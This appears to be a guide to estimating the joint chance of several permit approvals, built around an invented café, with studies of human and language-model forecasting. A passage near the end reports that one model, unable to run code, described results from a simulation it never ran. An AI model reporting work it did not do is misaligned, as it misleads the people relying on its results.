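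*Conjunctive-probability neglect* means overestimating the chance that several required things will all happen. It is easy to confuse with the mistake people make in the "Linda problem" from Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Participants read a description of Linda, who sounds like a feminist and not much like a bank teller. Most then judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The extra detail misleads people because it makes Linda fit her description better.

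In the Linda problem, people rate "bank teller and feminist" as more likely than "bank teller" because the added detail fits Linda's description. That explanation doesn't apply here, because a second permit doesn't make a café plan fit anything better. A forecaster can also avoid the Linda mistake and still be badly wrong. If two independent steps each have a 70% chance of success, a 60% estimate for both is lower than the chance of either step, but the correct figure is 49% (0.7 × 0.7).

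### Doctors and executives

Professional experience does not seem to prevent the error. Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin (2022), in *Analysis of Physicians’ Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*, surveyed 215 doctors about outcomes that needed two steps. In one scenario, a baby was lying brow first, and a vaginal birth required the baby to turn and the delivery then to go well from the new position. Each doctor estimated the chance of each step and the chance that both would happen. 78% of the doctors rated both steps happening as at least as likely as one of the steps alone. On average, their estimates for both steps exceeded the product of their own figures for each step by 13 to 20 percentage points, depending on the version of the survey. Only one doctor gave the exact product.

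Obstetricians who estimated the two steps before the whole made the error about as often (70%) as those who estimated the whole first (75%). Many of their figures were round numbers that would have been easy to multiply. Arkes and colleagues concluded that the doctors did not know the multiplication rule or did not recognize that it applied.

People may be averaging the probabilities instead of multiplying them, which would turn 70% and 50% into 60% rather than 35%. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, tested a model in which people take a weighted average of the separate probabilities. They also found that memory aids reduced the overestimates, but more experience with the separate events did not. Averaging can't explain every case, because about 12% of the doctors gave the whole a higher chance than either step. Juslin, Lindskog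 and Mayerhofer (2015) concluded from three experiments that people have some sense of how probabilities combine but cannot multiply them intuitively except in the simplest cases. An agent can avoid the problem by doing the calculation, whether or not its language model shares the human bias.

The principal may be too optimistic even when the agent reports the correct combined probability. *Interdependence, Perception, and Investment Choices* (Adner and Feiler, 2019) describes five experiments on projects that depend on several partners. In one, some executives considered a venture that needed two partners, each with a 45% chance of success, while others considered one that needed six partners, each with a 75% chance. Those who considered the six-partner venture were more confident in it and would pay more for it, although its chance of success was lower, at 18% rather than 20%.

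In another experiment, some participants saw only a project's overall chance of success, while others saw the chance for each part and then the same overall chance. Those who saw the parts were more optimistic, even though nobody had to calculate anything. Adner and Feiler caution that results from such simplified experiments may not apply to real organizations. Still, a principal who reads "95%, 98%, 80% and 70%" just before the total may be too optimistic.

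### Multiplying the café's approvals

The exact method for combining approvals is the *chain rule*. For four approvals A, B, C and D, it is

P(all four) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) × P(D | A, B and C)

The vertical bar means "given". If A is the landlord's consent and B is the food registration, P(B | A) is the chance that the food office registers the café given that the landlord has agreed. The rule holds for any set of approvals, but the later factors can be hard to estimate because each one is conditional on every earlier approval. Approvals are *independent* if one gatekeeper's decision gives no information about another's. The agent can then multiply the ordinary approval rates.

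In the invented café example, the agent gives the landlord's consent a 95% chance, the food registration 98%, the outdoor seating permit 80% and the alcohol licence 70%. The 70% is the earlier estimate of 67%, rounded to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose none of the applicants in the records behind it had revised and reapplied, so that it is the chance of approval on the first attempt, like the other three figures. If the approvals are independent, the chance of getting all four is

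0.95 × 0.98 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.52

The plan is only slightly more likely to succeed than to fail, though a principal who glanced at the four chances might expect something close to their average of 86%.

### How much dependence can change the answer

The agent can work out how wrong the 52% could be if the approvals are not independent. Suppose 100 cafés have the same chances and every gatekeeper decides on every café, even one that another gatekeeper has refused. The landlords refuse 5 cafés, the food office 2, the police 20 and the licensing office 30, for 57 refusals in total.

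If every refusal falls on a different café, 57 cafés fail, the most possible, and 43 get all four approvals. At least 30 must fail, because the licensing office alone turns down 30. If all the other refusals fall on those same 30, the remaining 70 get all four approvals. The true chance therefore lies between 43% and 70%, however the gatekeepers' decisions are related.

The same reasoning works for any number of approvals with chances *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

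1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + … + (1 − *p*ₙ)] ≤ P(all) ≤ the smallest *p*

If the left-hand side is negative, the lower limit is zero. Mathematicians know these limits as the Fréchet bounds.

Refusals often occur together because several approvers may respond to the same facts. The police and the licensing office both consider the effect on neighbours. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the neighbours will object, and that the two decisions are otherwise independent.

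| | Chance | Seating permit | Alcohol licence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours object | 25% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Neighbours do not object | 75% | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Overall | | 80% | 70% | 59% |

Each approval is as likely overall as before, but the chance of getting both the police's agreement and the alcohol licence is 59% instead of 56% (0.80 × 0.70). Once the police have agreed, the chance of the licence rises from 70% to 74% (0.59 / 0.80), because their approval makes it less likely that the neighbours are objecting. The chance of all four approvals becomes 55% (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.59).

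Even this fairly strong connection adds only three points to the estimate. Asking the neighbours whether they plan to object would be far more useful, because the chance of all four approvals is 19% if they do and 67% if they don't. The principal can find out in a few conversations before she signs a lease.

Dependence can also lower the chance of getting every approval. Suppose the police will approve the tables only if they stand well away from a pedestrian crossing, and the only other space is under someone's bedroom window. Satisfying the police would then make the licensing office more likely to refuse. An agent that sees such a conflict should lower its estimate for the alcohol licence given police approval.

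### A second attempt and the agent's own part

The definition of success allows the agent to revise each application once. If the first attempt has a chance *p*, and a revised application has a chance *r* of succeeding after the first has failed, then

P(approved within two attempts) = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

Suppose the agent expects half of refused seating applications to succeed after a revision, and 40% of refused alcohol applications. The chance of a seating permit rises to 90% (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50), and the chance of an alcohol licence to 82% (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.40). The agent leaves the other two figures alone, because a landlord who says no probably means it and the food registration is already almost certain. The chance of all four is now

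0.95 × 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.82 = 0.69

A single revision of two applications added 17 points. People may overlook this gain, since Bar-Hillel's participants underestimated the chance of succeeding at least once in several tries.

An agent can exaggerate the gain by assuming that a second attempt has the same chance as the first. Using 80% and 70% again for the second attempts would give 96% and 91%, and a total of 81%. But a refusal is evidence that the application has a problem, so *r* should usually be lower than *p* unless the gatekeeper has named a fault that the agent can fix. The best source for *r* is the success rate of past applicants who tried again. Even that may be too high for a typical case, because applicants with hopeless proposals tend not to reapply.

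The estimate must also account for the agent's own possible failures, but only those that the approval rates leave out, such as never sending one of the applications or spending more than €40,000 before the café opens. If the agent has a 90% chance of avoiding all of these, the estimate falls to 62% (0.69 × 0.90). None of the figures takes the 26-week deadline into account, so 62% is the chance of getting the approvals eventually.

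The agent can use the same figures to estimate the odds for a less ambitious café.

| What the café offers | Approvals needed | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee indoors | Landlord, food | 84% |
| Coffee indoors and outside | Landlord, food, seating | 75% |
| Coffee and wine indoors | Landlord, food, alcohol | 69% |
| Coffee and wine indoors and outside | All four | 62% |

The principal should not add the 84% to the 62%, because any café that gets all four approvals also gets the two it needs to sell coffee indoors. Subtracting the 62% from the 84% gives a 22% chance that she will be able to open but not with everything she wanted. There is a 16% chance that she won't be able to open at all. Whether the plan is worth trying may depend on whether a café that only sells coffee indoors could pay the rent.

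### Seventy clearances in Oakland

A plan that needs many approvals can have poor odds even if each approval is nearly certain. In *Implementation*, Pressman and Wildavsky (1984; first published 1973) counted 70 "clearances", or agreements, that a US government development programme in Oakland, California, needed in order to go ahead. If each clearance independently had a 99% chance, the chance of getting all 70 would be 0.99⁷⁰, or 49%. At 95% each, it would be less than 3%.

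Some policies that need many approvals do succeed, and Elinor Bowen suggested in 1982 how that could happen. Pressman and Wildavsky had multiplied the probabilities of the approvals as though each were a single, independent attempt. Bowen also considered repeated attempts and chances that change after earlier decisions, and her conclusions were much more optimistic. The tactics she discussed were persistence, packaging several approvals together, creating a bandwagon, and scaling the policy back so that it needs less agreement.

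An invented calculation shows how powerful three of these could be, starting from 70 independent clearances at 95% each.

| Tactic | What changes | Chance of all 70 |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 3% |
| Persistence | Every refusal leads to a second attempt, also with a 95% chance | 84% |
| Packaging | Ten decisions at 95% cover seven clearances each | 60% |
| Bandwagon | After the first ten clearances, the rest have a 99.9% chance each | 56% |

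These results depend on generous assumptions. If a second attempt succeeded only half the time, trying again would raise the chance to 17% instead of 84%. A gatekeeper may also hesitate longer over a package than over any single item in it, and one objection could then block all seven clearances.

The café's agent could use milder versions of the same tactics. It could ask the city for one meeting about the whole plan, so that the offices raise conflicting demands before anyone draws the table layout. It could enclose the seating permit with the alcohol application if the office is likely to care that the police have already looked at the site. Bowen's fourth tactic, reducing the policy, corresponds to opening without wine or outdoor tables. But the agent should raise a probability only if it has some reason to think the tactic works on this gatekeeper. It also must not create a bandwagon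 by describing a pending approval as certain.

Alexander (1989) was more critical of the original model in *Improbable Implementation*. He concluded that its result depended on its assumptions and calculations, that its probabilities had no empirical basis, and that it described only one special case of how policies are carried out. He also suggested that success may require organizations to depend on one another, whereas in Pressman and Wildavsky's calculation every additional participant only adds risk.

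The lack of data is a serious problem when there are so many steps. Few people could tell from experience whether an official agrees 95% or 99% of the time, but over 70 clearances that difference changes the chance of getting them all from 3% to 49%. The café's estimate is more reliable because it has only four approvals, and the agent can look up past decisions for most of them.

### When multiplying gives too low an answer

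Multiplying many guessed probabilities can make an estimate far too pessimistic, although people who judge a whole plan by intuition tend to be too optimistic. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for US president, which Trump went on to win. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages Silver thought Trump had to survive: a free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and 0.5⁶ is just under 2%.

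One surprising result does not prove that 2% was unreasonable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, made a more specific criticism in March 2016, when Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets, where people bet on future events, put the chance at 74%. Yudkowsky called Silver's way of reasoning the *multiple-stage fallacy*.

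His main objection is that forecasters don't use truly conditional probabilities. Silver had probably imagined the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates. But a Trump who had already won several contests was likely to be a stronger candidate than most people had assumed. It is hard to revise a view as much after imagining a surprising success as after seeing one.

Suppose a candidate must pass several stages. There is a 40% chance that he is strong, in which case he has an 80% chance of passing each stage, and a 60% chance that he is weak, in which case he has a 30% chance. Before the race, his chance of passing any single stage is 50% (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3). Passing the first stage makes it more likely that he is strong, which raises his chance of passing the next one to 62%.

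| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, given that he passed all earlier stages | 50% | 62% | 71% | 76% | 79% | 79% |

The candidate has an 11% chance of passing all six, almost seven times the 1.6% you get by multiplying six 50% chances together. After passing the first four, the candidate has a 62% chance of passing the last two.

Yudkowsky also points out that people avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who has read about overconfidence may hesitate to give any stage 98%, so each stage they add lowers the total, and a sceptic who wants a low answer can keep adding stages. Forecasters may also treat a stage as essential when it can be bypassed. For example, Arbital notes that Trump collected enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention, so he did not need to win the sixth stage as Silver had imagined it.

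Silver himself puts more of the blame on guesswork. His early figures were "subjective odds" and did not come from a statistical model, according to *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016). The modern nomination process dates only from 1972, so there were few past races to learn from. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes him as saying that history made Trump an underdog, but that the sample probably wasn't large enough to justify such a low figure. He later thought he should have started at 10–12%, according to *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang, 2016). With six equal stages, that would mean about a 69% chance of passing each, instead of 50%.

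Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use the method. His other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that future doctors could revive people frozen after death. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman said that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps going well, and that he had wanted the answer to be high. He argued that going through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy. He also said the method works fairly well for estimating how many people will get through each step of an everyday process such as a sale. But he admitted that his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that these alone implied a 75% chance of failure.

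An agent seeking permits is in a better position than Silver or Kaufman. A licensing office has usually decided many similar applications, so the agent can use recorded approval rates where Silver had to guess. The offices it applies to also use partly different criteria, so one approval is weaker evidence about the next than one primary win is about another. Yudkowsky's criticism seems right about long chains of guesses, but it is not a good reason to stop multiplying a few well-supported approval rates.

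The agent can still make the same mistake by dividing an approval into too many parts. It might replace the food registration's 98% with three steps: the form arrives, an official accepts the kitchen, and the office enters the café in its register. Giving each step a cautious 95% would reduce the chance to 86%, even though nothing about the café had changed. It is safer to use one factor for each gatekeeper and split it only if there are records for the parts.

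Lowering every probability to be safe causes a similar problem. If the agent took five percentage points off each of the café's four original probabilities, the combined probability would fall from 52% to 41%. A principal who wants a safety margin should apply it once, when she decides how much money to risk. Before choosing a probability for a later approval, the agent should imagine that the earlier ones have been granted and ask what would most likely explain that.

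### Comparing the product with whole projects

The completion rate of similar projects is a good check on the product because it already reflects any approvals the agent overlooked, second attempts and any dependence between gatekeepers. Suppose the agent finds 40 earlier cafés whose owners sought the same four approvals, and 23 of them got all four and opened. That is 58%, compared with the agent's estimate of 62%. With only 40 cases, chance alone could easily produce a gap of four points, so the agent can keep its estimate.

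If only 12 of the 40 (30%) had succeeded, the agent would need to find out why. The chances of failure are now 5%, 2%, 10% and 18% for the gatekeepers and 10% for the agent's own part. They add up to 45%, so if all five are right, the chance of success is at least 55%, however the steps depend on one another. Bad luck is unlikely to explain a gap this large over 40 cases. Either at least one of the chances of failure is too low for those cafés, or something is missing from the list.

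Before changing anything, the agent should check that the two figures measure the same outcome. Some of the 28 failed cafés may have had every approval and run out of money, as happens to power plants with signed grid agreements. Others may have given up after one refusal, while this principal is willing to try again. If such differences don't explain the gap, the agent should check whether it overlooked an approval or used an approval rate that leaves out withdrawn applications.

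If the completion rate is well above the product of the approval probabilities, the agent may have set those probabilities too low, counted the same obstacle under two gatekeepers, or missed a legitimate alternative route. Dependence between the approvals could not fully explain a rate above 82%, the chance of the least likely approval.

Sometimes the agent will find no explanation, and then it should combine the two figures instead of choosing the one it prefers. It can use the formula for small samples, with the 40 cafés as the local cases and the product in place of the wider class's rate. The weight should reflect how good the evidence behind the product is. The estimate for the alcohol licence rests on the equivalent of only nine cases, after the agent halved its weight, so ten is a reasonable choice:

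(12 + 10 × 0.62) / (40 + 10) = 36%

This estimate is rightly much closer to the record of whole projects than to the product, because the record comes from 40 real cafés and the product is based partly on guesses.

If an unusual plan has no comparable whole projects, the agent can still check part of the product of probabilities. For example, it could look at restaurants that received a seating permit and then applied for an alcohol licence, and count how many got the licence. If 74% did, and the office's general approval rate is 70%, the agent should use 74% in the chain rule.

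## How well language models forecast gatekeepers' decisions

The café's agent took its approval rates from past decisions. It could instead use its language model to estimate the chance that the licensing office will say yes. Where an office publishes no decisions, the model's estimate may be the only one available.

Researchers have scored many language model forecasts against actual outcomes, but the large public tests mostly cover elections, markets, sport and the weather rather than permits, licences or grants. A café's application for an alcohol licence will have no news coverage or betting odds, and the decision may depend on a neighbour's letter that is not online. The public tests can still measure how well models weigh evidence and how good their probabilities are, but not whether a model has any information about a particular office.

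### Forecasts of world events

Models have quickly become good at forecasting in general. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but it was 20 points a year earlier.

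Single models do less well against a prediction market. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, tested 12 models on 230 questions from the market Polymarket, all of which opened and closed between March and May 2026. The models could search 18.8 million news articles, but only those dated on or before the day of the forecast, so that they could not look up the answer. Every model had a worse Brier score than the market prices from the same dates. The best scored 0.546 and the market 0.498. (Most of the questions had more than two possible answers, so these figures are not comparable with scores for yes-or-no forecasts.)

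These results are compatible because errors partly cancel out in a team of bots, and Ye and colleagues chose questions on which the market was hard to beat. They required active trading and dropped questions where the market was already nearly certain of the right answer.

All 12 models forecast better with research tools than without. With tools, their average score improved from 0.670 in the first third of the time a question was open to 0.606 in the last third. Most of that improvement came on dates when the models recorded more new evidence. Without tools, the average score stayed flat. Ye and colleagues kept only questions with enough news coverage to support an informed forecast. A café's application generates almost no news, so an agent that only searches the web may do little better than a model with no tools. It would learn more by phoning the office or requesting its past decisions.

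The software around a model also affects its forecasts. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a forecasting system called Branchus and compares it with five other designs, using four language models. The questions came from that day's news and had answers the next day. All 23 combinations picked the right answer between 69% and 74% of the time. Branchus's advantage was mainly in its probabilities, which had the best Brier score for three of the four models. In mid-August, a small Qwen model using specialized forecasting software ranked third on the public leaderboard FutureX, well above GPT-5.5 with a search tool. A developer may therefore gain more by improving how an agent gathers and weighs evidence than by paying for a larger model. But skill at forecasting the next day's news may not carry over to forecasting a decision that an office takes months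 to make.

### Prompting for base rates

People forecast better when they start from a base rate, so a developer might tell the model to do the same. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried this on four models from 2024, using 100 questions with answers due that December. One prompt told the model to consider how often similar events had happened before, then adjust for the details of the case. It improved the Brier score by 0.011 over a plain request for a probability, a gain of about 5% given average scores between 0.21 and 0.23.

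Another prompt, which told the model to reason in frequencies, gained 0.014. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction for the 37 prompts the researchers tested against the plain one. Without that correction, about two prompts would have looked significant by chance at the usual 5% level, even if none had any effect.

Some prompts made the forecasts less accurate. Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning significantly worsened the Brier score, by 0.030, and increased the forecasts' average distance from 50% from 13 points to 20. Warning the models against overconfidence made no difference. In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined several prompts and added two early reasoning models, and again no prompt reliably helped.

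Newer models may respond differently, but the prompt alone may not help much. The researchers gave the models no records, so a model told to start from the historical frequency had to recall or invent one. The café's agent can give its model the office's record of six approvals out of eight, along with the regional rate of 60%.

### Do models expect too much success?

A model's remembered base rates may also be too optimistic. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) argues that models inherit a bias from scientific journals, which mostly publish successes. It cites a comparison of psychology papers in which 96% of ordinary papers reported a positive result, compared with 44% of papers that journals had promised to publish whatever the outcome. Models could be similarly biased about permits, because people who open a café tend to write about it more than people who were denied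 a permit.

This hypothesis is untested, and Lee presents no data from models. He proposes giving models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and comparing the models' estimated chances of success with the outcomes. Trials would be a demanding test, since more than 90% of the drug candidates that enter them are never approved.

The design would need two changes to settle the question. Its main measure, the AUROC, would not change if a model added 20 points to every forecast, so the study should compare the average forecast with the actual success rate to reveal the optimism. It should also use only trials that ended after the models were trained, because the training data may include the results of older ones.

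Lee also suggests showing models related trials before they forecast, and predicts that showing only successful ones would make the forecasts worse. An agent can easily guard against this by including refused and withdrawn applications among its examples. But it shouldn't subtract a fixed amount for optimism until someone has measured whether the bias exists and how large it is.

### From "probably each" to "probably both"

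Gatekeepers often answer informally before they decide. Suppose the landlord says he will probably agree, and an official says the licence will probably come through. The café may still be unlikely to get both, since two independent 70% chances multiply to 49%.

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested whether 29 models recognize that two things can each be probable without both together being probable, in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. In one version, the model read that two people would each probably be at a party and was asked whether both probably would. The other version asked the same kind of question about one person who would probably attend an event and would probably give a presentation. The right answer in both versions is no, which models gave on average 52% of the time for two people and 39% of the time for one person doing two things.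 The second version is closer to the case of one café that needs two permits.

A model's accuracy could depend heavily on the wording. Qwen3 14B was right every time with the first wording and 4% of the time with the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 96% to 56%. Gemma 4 31B was right every time with both.

A high score on these questions can be misleading, because a model that always answers "no" would get them all right. GPT-5.4-mini rejected the faulty inference about 95% of the time, but it also tended to reject a valid one. When it was told that two people would probably both be at a party, it agreed only 23% of the time that the first person would probably be there. Hasan and colleagues found a bias towards "yes" or "no" in most of the models.

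The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning or set it low wherever they could, so the results show how models answer when they reply immediately. Even so, an agent should not pass words like "probably" from one step to the next. It can ask the official roughly what share of such applications succeed, write down a number, and multiply it by the estimates for the other steps.

### Betting against a model's forecasts

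An old way to test whether a set of probabilities makes sense is to treat each one as the price of a ticket that pays €1 if the event happens, then check whether a trader could make a guaranteed profit by buying and selling at those prices. Such a set of bets is called a *Dutch book*. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities contradict each other.

Suppose the café's agent asks its model three questions in separate conversations. The model gives the alcohol licence a 70% chance, the licence together with the seating permit 59%, and the licence without the seating permit 20%. The last two should add up to 70%, but they total 79%. If each forecast were the price of a ticket that pays €1 when its outcome happens, a trader could buy the first ticket for 70 cents and sell the other two for 79 cents together. If the café gets the licence, the trader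 collects €1 on the first ticket and pays out €1 on one of the others. If it doesn't, no ticket pays. The trader keeps 9 cents either way, an average of 3 cents per ticket.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) used this guaranteed profit to measure how badly models contradict themselves. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked, one question at a time, how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2.

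They then asked GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent model, harder questions. Asking about combinations, such as two stocks both falling sharply on the same day, added 0.24 cents to the profit, more than the model's total on the simple questions. Part of such an increase is automatic, because each extra question gives the trader another bet. But contradictions also grew when the researchers kept the number of questions fixed and linked them more closely. An agent has to estimate combined probabilities like these when its task has several gatekeepers.

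The way the researchers asked mattered a great deal:

- When they counted how many of the 60 returns fell in each range and gave the model the totals, it contradicted itself less.
- When they told the model to do the counting, it contradicted itself much more, perhaps because it counted again for each question and got different results.
- When they asked all 14 questions about a stock at once, the contradictions almost disappeared.
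- When they added "I'm feeling really optimistic about this", the contradictions grew. They also grew when the user mentioned a gut feeling of 70%.

The café's principal may well tell the agent how much she hopes the plan will work. The agent should leave that out when it asks a model for a probability.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar benefit from asking related questions together. They tested three models on 30 sets of questions about future events. When they asked the questions in a set in separate conversations, the models contradicted themselves on more than half the sets in almost every comparison. When they asked them in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself on 10% of the sets and Gemma 4 31B on one of the 30.

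However, a model that answers all the questions in one conversation may adjust its later answers to match the first, even if the first was wrong. Using separate conversations leaves disagreements between answers visible, which can help an agent find its mistakes.

### Checking an answer against its parts

An agent can also ask a model for a probability directly, ask separately for the probabilities it depends on, and check whether the answers agree. Suppose the model gives the same figures for the neighbours' objections as the café's agent used, which combine to a 70% chance of an alcohol licence. If the model puts the chance at 80% when asked directly, at least one of its answers must be wrong.

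Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, ran this check on seven recent models. Each model worked out a probability from a set of records, such as the past accuracy of several news sources and their reports on whether a factory would close. Potash asked each question in a separate conversation and measured the gaps in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The gap between 80% and 70% in the café example is 0.54.

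The models made almost no errors on simple problems that stated every number. They did worse on claims with several parts that all had to be true, especially when the records used words such as "usually" instead of numbers. The table shows the average gaps for those claims.

| Model | Records in numbers | Records in words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
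| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

A gap of 0.80 is the difference between 50% and 69%. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its estimates for the parts implied, which would fit the human tendency to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen. Gemini's tended to be lower, so an agent can't use the same correction for every model.

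A large gap between a model's direct answer and the figure built from the pieces is a warning sign. Direct answers with a gap above 0.5 were two to five times as far from the truth as those with a gap of 0.1 or less. But the size of the gap doesn't indicate which answer to trust. When the two differed by more than 0.5, the figure built from the pieces was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku.

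Splitting one guess into several smaller guesses did not make it more accurate. For every model, the estimate built from its own smaller guesses was closer to the truth than its single guess on fewer than half of the problems.

Asking a question several times in different words and averaging the answers helps with some models. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps varied around zero as the wording changed, so averaging would reduce them, while Gemini's mostly persisted across wordings. Longer reasoning did not seem to help. The two most consistent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, and when Potash compared different wordings of the same question, answers to the wordings that led to more reasoning were no more consistent.

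DeepSeek made one of the rare errors on fully numerical problems, and the error is relevant to permits. It had to estimate the chance that a battery would keep its capacity if charged slowly. The records showed how many batteries kept their capacity after slow and fast charging, but technicians had mostly used slow charging on batteries from the better production line. DeepSeek answered 67%, the rate among slowly charged batteries. The correct figure was 60.5%, because some of slow charging's apparent benefit came from the production line.

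An agent could make the same mistake if it noticed that applicants who hire a consultant get licences more often. Applicants who can afford consultants may also have better premises, in which case hiring one would raise the café's chance by less than the difference in approval rates.

### Why consistent forecasts can still be wrong

Suppose a model gives each of the café's four approvals a 99% chance, treats them as independent, and puts the chance of getting all four at 96%. These figures are consistent with each other, so no trader could guarantee a profit by betting against them, but they are far too high if the offices refuse three applications in ten.

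Andrews and Sarkar found that the more consistent of their 15 models were usually more accurate too, as measured by Brier score. But the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while the guaranteed profits differed a hundredfold, so a large improvement in consistency might bring only a small gain in accuracy.

Correcting an inconsistency can even make a good forecast worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These can't both be right, because anyone who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%. The smallest correction sets both chances to 45%. This improves both forecasts if the true chances are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast worse, because 40% was already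 correct.

To decide which forecast to change, the researchers looked at the reasoning behind each one. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model writes questions related to the original one, such as its opposite, a full set of alternatives, or stricter and looser versions.
2. GPT-5.1, with a search tool, forecasts each question separately and gives its reasons.
3. A smaller model reads all the forecasts and reasons together and revises the probabilities. The researchers trained it to be accurate, to avoid contradictions, and to stay fairly close to the original forecasts.

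They tested the method on 1,587 questions from mid-2026 and compared it with simpler ones. In the table, a negative number is an improvement.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions between alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model reads the reasons | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest correction that removes all contradictions | −2.8% | −100% |
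| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% |

The last two methods removed every contradiction, but one barely improved accuracy and the other reduced it. Without the written reasons, the trained model's accuracy gain fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. An agent that can't train a model could get most of the benefit by averaging ten forecasts, which needs no special software.

The method covers only opposites, complete sets of alternatives, and cases where one event implies another. Yuan and colleagues leave looser relationships to future work. With the café's original figures, an estimate above 70% for all four approvals would break the last rule, because the alcohol licence alone had a 70% chance. Any lower estimate would pass, even 1%, although the four separate chances imply at least 43%. An agent therefore also needs the limits from the previous calculation.

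### Dividing the work between the model and code

These results suggest using the model for reading and judgement, and code for counting and arithmetic.

| Leave to the model | Do in code |
|---|---|
| Read past decisions and record each outcome and the reason for it | Count the outcomes and calculate the approval rate |
| Look for facts that set the present case apart | Combine local records with the wider class |
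| Estimate a chance for which there are no records | Multiply the chances and allow for second attempts |
| List related outcomes | Check that their probabilities fit together |

The model can write the code itself, as long as it also runs it. Filbry and colleagues asked models to identify a protein from a series of experiments in a made-up science problem. With reasoning turned on, recent models calculated the probabilities almost exactly in the simple version. The hard version needed a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized this, but when it couldn't run code, it reported results from a simulation it had never run. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and its answers were close to correct.

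The agent must also decide how far the model's judgement should move the approval rate. The café's estimate for the alcohol licence was 67%, with the weight of six approvals in nine cases. Suppose the model reads the finished application and gives it 80%, because the owner has run a bar before without complaints. If the agent counts this opinion as two extra cases, the estimate becomes

(6 + 2 × 0.80) / (9 + 2) = 69%

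The model's opinion deserves this weight only if it uses information that the approval rate leaves out. If the model has only read the same nine cases and is more optimistic about them, adding its opinion counts the same evidence twice.

The agent can decide how much weight to give the model's forecasts by testing the model on the office's old decisions. It would show the model each application as filed, hide everything written later, and score the forecasts. Recent decisions are best, since the model may have seen older ones in training. If the office approves 67% of applications, forecasting 67% every time gives a Brier score of 0.22. If the model can't beat that on a few dozen old cases, the agent should not use its forecasts to adjust the estimate.

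## Estimating time and cost

The café has a 62% chance of eventually getting its four approvals, but the principal wants to open within 26 weeks and can spend no more than €40,000 before then. To estimate the chance of meeting both limits, the agent needs separate figures for its own working time and for the time gatekeepers will keep it waiting.

### How well agents forecast their own work

In October 2026, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko published a direct test of working-time estimates. They asked three agents how many minutes each of 222 tasks would take, then ran the tasks in separate sessions with no time limit. The tasks included science questions, office work, programming and research.

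| Agent | Forecasts too high | Median forecast | Median actual time | Typical error | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 min | 6 min | 3.8× | 3× |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 min | 10 min | 2.9× | 1.4× |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 min | 13 min | 2.6× | 1.3× |

The typical error measures the size of a miss regardless of direction, so a forecast of 30 minutes for a 10-minute task and a forecast of 10 minutes for a 30-minute task are both wrong by a factor of three. In the last column, high and low forecasts partly cancel out. Sol's forecasts were too high by a fairly steady factor, so a developer could improve them by dividing by three. A similar correction would do little to improve Astra's or Fable's forecasts, because about a third of them were not too high.

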